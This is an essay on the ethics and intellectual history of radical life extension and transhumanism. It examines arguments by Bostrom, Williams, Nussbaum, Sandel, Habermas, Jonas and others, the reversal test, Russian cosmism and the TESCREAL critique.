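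Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" argues that we have compelling reasons to end ageing, because ageing is morally just like the dragon that the people in the story have compelling reasons to kill. Bostrom wants the added years to be healthy rather than spent in illness. He estimates that about 70 people die for every minute of delay, or 37 million a year.

Even in the fable, haste is not always right. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist offers to fire at once, which would save 700,000 people. The king refuses, because a miss would set the project back four years, and about 146 million people would die in that time. On those figures, a week of further checks is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point.

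The story is a good answer to anyone who accepts ageing only because it has always existed, but it is less convincing as an analogy. The dragon lives outside its victims, who are healthy when it eats them, and killing it doesn't change much for everyone else. Ending ageing would change families, careers, governments and the number of children, and the dispute is largely about whether those changes would be acceptable. Still, they would have to be very bad to outweigh 37 million deaths a year.

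### Whether a very long life would be worth living

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought living forever would be unbearable. His 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek, whose heroine has used an elixir to remain 42 for three centuries. She has become bored and cold, and refuses another dose.

Against Professional Philosophy's *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020) separates two theses in Williams's essay, that death is normally bad for the person who dies and that immortality would be intolerable. Both rely on what Williams called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up. Death does harm by frustrating these desires. But Williams thought that they would run out in an endless life. If your character stayed the same, you would eventually do everything that could interest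 a person like you. If it changed enough to supply new interests, you would have little reason now to look forward to the life of someone so different from you.

John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" that only some pleasures wear out. Few people want to climb the same mountain a thousand times, but people can enjoy music, food, sex or prayer indefinitely if they leave enough time in between. People also change a great deal in an ordinary life. A student of twenty may look forward to being sixty even though she knows her tastes will be different.

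Ending ageing would not make anyone immortal in Williams's sense, because people would still die from accidents and violence. Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years of remaining life corresponds to a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,400. At that risk, half of all people would die within 970 years, and fewer than one in a thousand would reach 10,000. Anyone who found life unbearable could presumably refuse further treatment, as Čapek's heroine did. Even if Williams is right about eternity, his argument gives no reason to think that eighty years are enough.

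Martha Nussbaum objects that some goods depend on vulnerability. In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers Odysseus an ageless and deathless life with her, and he chooses to go home to his mortal wife. Nussbaum thinks readers understand his choice because the Greek gods lack much of what people admire. Courage means facing the risk of death or serious injury, which a god never does. Parents' devotion matters so much partly because a child is fragile. If she is right, removing human limits would take away some of the goods people hope to enjoy for longer.

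An ageless person could still drown, go blind or lose a friend, and would risk losing more years of life by jumping into a river to save a stranger. Nussbaum later came to doubt her argument that virtues such as courage depend on death. The argument applies better to uploads, because someone with backup copies elsewhere would risk very little in the river. Even then, preserving opportunities for courage seems a weak reason to keep death, since few people would keep a dangerous disease in circulation so that nurses could be brave.

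### Designed children and a world with few births

Michael Sandel, in "The Case against Perfection" (2004), objects less to the results of enhancement than to the wish for mastery behind it. He thinks parents should regard children as gifts and stay open to the "unbidden", meaning qualities the parents did not choose. He also predicts a loss of solidarity. People share the costs of illness through insurance partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. Similarly, successful people have reason to share their wealth if they see their talents as luck. If parents selected those talents, the successful might feel that they owed others nothing.

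Sandel accepts medicine, which he sees as restoring natural abilities rather than enhancing them. Ageing is a difficult case for this distinction, since a drug that slowed it would probably also prevent cancer, heart disease and dementia. His argument that enhancement would weaken solidarity is a prediction, and a government could still tax people whose parents had bought them good memories.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Jürgen Habermas worries about how choosing a child's genetic traits would affect the relationship between parent and child. He argues that a child can question an upbringing, and later reject it, but can't argue with a genetic programme. People whose parents had chosen their traits might not see their lives as their own, or themselves as their parents' equals. He makes an exception for preventing serious illness, because we can assume the child would agree.

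Unmodified people did not choose their genes either, and better health or memory would give a child more possible lives to choose from. Habermas's argument is therefore strongest against parents who want a particular life for a child, such as a musical career. It hardly applies to adults who alter themselves, but it would apply very strongly to digital minds, because their makers could choose what those minds wanted.

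The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people who can damage the whole future should give more weight to warnings than to promises. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he says that the effects of our actions should be compatible with the permanence of "genuine human life". Longtermists who work on extinction risk would accept most of this, but perhaps not the word "genuine", which seems to exclude a posthuman successor.

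Jonas also argued that death makes room for birth, and that every generation needs newcomers who see the world for the first time. If the population stays constant, longer lives do mean fewer births, because the number of births a year equals the population divided by the average lifespan. A country of 70 million people would have 875,000 births a year if they lived for 80 years, but only 50,000 if they lived for 1,400. Schools would almost disappear, and people who gained power could keep it for centuries. A growing population would allow more births, but no population can grow exponentially forever, even in space. These effects are a better reason for caution than boredom is, though a country could limit terms of office long before it needed to let people die.

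### The reversal test

Most people who think much longer lives would be bad don't want shorter lives either. Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect in *The Reversal Test* that the reason is status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one. They cite a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had reliable service, 60 percent preferred to keep it and 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58 percent preferred to keep it and 6 percent chose the reliable one.

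The test is to ask someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would also be bad to decrease it. Anyone who says yes is claiming that the present amount is better than any amount slightly above or below it. Few amounts have that property, so the claim needs a reason.

The President's Council on Bioethics made this kind of claim about lifespan. It described problems that much longer lives might cause, but said it would not want to reverse the gains of the past century. Bostrom and Ord ask why the present span should be the right one. They consider four possible answers, mainly for the case of intelligence, and most of their replies carry over to lifespan:

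- Evolution may have set the best value. But it favoured reproduction in prehistoric conditions, not happiness in modern ones.
- The change may be costly. But redesigning pensions and careers would happen once, while the benefit would be permanent.
- The effects are uncertain. But unexpected effects can be good as well as bad.
- We may have no duty to create people with better lives. But this treatment would help people who already exist.

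They then propose a double reversal test. Suppose a pollutant is about to shorten healthy life by twenty years, and doctors have a safe treatment that permanently adds twenty. Nearly everyone would use the treatment to keep their current lifespan. Decades later the pollutant disappears, so people will now live twenty years longer than before unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would put the pollutant back or urge people to smoke to prevent this. If the extra years are worth keeping at that point, despite their costs and risks, it is hard to see why the treatment would have been a bad idea without the pollutant.

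This is a strong argument for adding twenty healthy years, but a weaker one for adding a thousand, and Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. One could repeat the test in twenty-year steps and ask opponents at which step they would bring the pollutant back. Jonas could answer that each step means fewer children, and that the loss eventually becomes too great even if no single step is decisive.

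The test also deals only with consequences, so it can't refute Habermas's claim about how parents should treat children. Bostrom and Ord say that Sandel may pass it, since he seems to want parents to have less control than they have now. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a different kind of conservatism. He argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing because it exists, even if we could replace it with something better. On his view, preferring human beings as they are need not be an error.

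### Purpose when nothing needs doing

If technology did solve these problems, people would need something to do with their long lives. Bostrom devotes *Deep Utopia* (2024) to this difficulty. He worries less about people losing paid work than about everything else they do losing its point. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill gave the same fitness, or to study if a machine could install the knowledge. Even a parent's efforts might not help the child if a robot were better at raising children.

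He answers that engineers could make pleasure plentiful and experience richer, for example by deepening people's response to beauty. People could do things for their own sake or set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole only by hitting it with a club. Some purposes would survive because they require a particular person. If you promised a friend who has since died that you would do something yourself, a machine can't keep that promise for you.

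The reply about games is convincing, since people already care intensely about arbitrary goals. Being needed is harder to replace, because a doctor who wants to save lives would not be satisfied with an artificial epidemic that had no real victims, and creating one that did would be monstrous. Bostrom also distinguishes the feeling of boredom, which engineers could remove, from a life that is monotonous. This makes Williams's problem harder, because someone altered never to feel bored could happily spend a thousand years counting blades of grass, and most of us would not look forward to that life.

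### The likeness to religious hope

Kurzweil and Bostrom both make the comparison with religion, which critics use as an insult. When an interviewer in the 2009 documentary *Transcendent Man* asked Kurzweil, who expects intelligence to fill the universe, whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom 2005) begins with ceremonial burial and ancient religious writings. Bostrom's essay on transhumanist values compares doubts about whether a posthuman would still be you with the same doubts about a purified soul in heaven.

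The historian David Noble tried to show that modern technological ambitions grew out of Christian ideas as well as resembling them. *The Religion of Technology* (1997) starts with medieval Christian writers who thought the useful arts could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. The evidence is good for some later figures. Francis Bacon wrote that the arts and sciences could partly restore the dominion over nature that humanity lost in the Fall, and the crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis while orbiting the Moon. For AI researchers, most of whom were not religious, Noble has to rely more on similarities between their language and that of religion.

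In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He finds that both describe a decaying world that will soon give way to a perfect one, where people receive new bodies. He also argues that such promises bring robotics money and prestige. The modern books do contain these themes, but the comparison fits optimists better than writers such as Yudkowsky, who think superintelligence could kill everyone and do not expect God to prevent it.

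Ideas about the singularity resemble religious ones, but that alone does not show that they came from religion. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that modern belief in progress is a secular form of Christian hope. Hans Blumenberg replied that people came to expect progress because they saw knowledge accumulate, and that God ending history from outside is very different from people improving it from within. People who fear death may also develop similar hopes independently.

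### Fedorov and the Russian cosmists

Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century librarian in Moscow, combined Christian and technological hope. Jonathan Ratcliffe's essay *Uncommon Tasks*, in The Latecomer, describes Fedorov's "common task" of raising from the dead everyone who had ever lived. He reasoned that we owe our lives to our parents, who owed theirs to their own parents, so the living must return the gift to every earlier generation. Science would find the atoms of the dead and recombine them, though he did not say how. The resurrected would far outnumber the living, so Fedorov also wanted humanity to control the weather and settle other worlds. By one modern estimate, about 117 billion people have been born, some fourteen times the present population.

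Fedorov's followers, later known as the Russian cosmists, included Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a founder of rocket science. Tsiolkovsky wanted to breed a superior species for space and eliminate people he considered inferior, whereas Fedorov wanted to bring back every human being, whatever they had done. The Latecomer adds that Tsiolkovsky denied ever having discussed space travel with Fedorov, which makes the famous link between them less certain.

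Fedorov's project resembles later ones in some details. Kurzweil kept his dead father's papers and has described a chatbot that answers questions in his father's words. But grief explains his wish to preserve his father without any Russian influence, and hardly anyone outside the Russian-speaking world knew of cosmism for most of the Soviet period. The influence of the British novelist Olaf Stapledon is better documented. Freeman Dyson took the idea of surrounding stars with collectors from Stapledon's *Star Maker*, and The Latecomer reports that Stapledon also influenced I. J. Good's thinking about networks of computers.

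Fedorov thought the living should serve the dead through the common task, and he wanted to begin at once. MacAskill, a longtermist, is concerned instead with people not yet born, and would put off settling space until after a long reflection.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that a bundle of movements they call TESCREAL motivates much of the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that the bundle's values come from Anglo-American eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism (an early, optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. *TESCREAL*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, dates the acronym to 2023. Gebru and Torres recommend building AI for defined tasks, so that researchers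 can test it for safety.

The personal links between these movements are well documented. In the 1990s, Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky all wrote on the extropians' mailing list. Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and in 2005 started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Ord and others later developed longtermist ideas. Effective altruism also grew from Peter Singer's arguments about global poverty and from efforts to compare charities, neither of which came from transhumanism. Cosmism has the weakest connection to the other movements, because the "C" in TESCREAL refers mainly to a modern version by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who borrowed the name from the Russian cosmists.

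Early transhumanism had connections with eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a vice-president of Britain's Eugenics Society in the 1930s and 1940s and became its president in 1959. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom discussed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought other changes would probably matter sooner. In 2023 he apologised for a 1996 email to the extropians' mailing list that contained a racist claim about intelligence.

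These documents show that eugenic ideas were present in part of the tradition, but not that such ideas explain why companies build general AI, since the prospect of enormous profits would be enough to explain that. Gebru and Torres also claim that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement and lead to harmful systems. Showing this would require evidence about the people who build the systems now, because biased training data can produce a biased system whatever its developers believe.

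Transhumanists reply that they want individuals to choose, whereas the old eugenicists used state coercion, including forced sterilisation. The difference is important, but Habermas uses the phrase "liberal eugenics" for a market in which parents choose, and competition could make enhancement hard to refuse.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the movements share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as the view that human minds are not unique and that intelligence should spread to the stars. But people who share them reach opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay kills people whom AI could have saved. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections. Globaia, which publishes a digest of the paper, notes that the paper's claim is about ideologies, not about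 what every member believes.

Torres has also called the bundle a secular religion. Brennan replies that atheists have long found purpose in improving the world, and that this is not sinister. The more serious worry is that believers might excuse harm for the sake of paradise, but the argument from vast stakes creates that danger whether or not it is called religious.

### What a history of the idea can explain

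Adam Becker, a science writer trained as an astrophysicist, brings many of these criticisms together in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an ideology of technological salvation that appeals to billionaires because it turns social problems into technical ones, makes the growth of their companies seem like a duty, and promises an escape from death. He also objects on technical grounds. He argues, for example, that even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would be a better home than Mars, which has poisonous soil, dangerous radiation and almost no air.

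That is a strong argument against settling Mars as a refuge, though it matters less for machines that can survive on bare rock. Becker's doubts about AI predate the 2026 evidence from inside AI companies and need checking against it. His account of motives is plausible for some people, but it doesn't show whether they are right about Mars or AI. Johannes Kepler, for example, looked for divine harmony in the planets' orbits, and his conclusion that they are ellipses was still very nearly correct.

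Motives matter when a forecast rests on someone's judgement, because a person who badly wants a result may expect it too soon. If hope of personal survival drove AI forecasts, people would tend to predict human-level AI shortly before their own likely deaths. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for that pattern in 95 dated predictions and did not find it. However, more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made, so the expected dates moved later as the years passed.

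Historians can use the comparison with religion to find blind spots in these visions, though only trials in ageing people can show whether a treatment works. Someone who sees death mainly as an engineering failure may give little thought to inheritance, to care for people the treatments don't help, or to rulers who never grow old. People who expect a complete transformation soon may also neglect the slow work of running hospitals and governments in the meantime.
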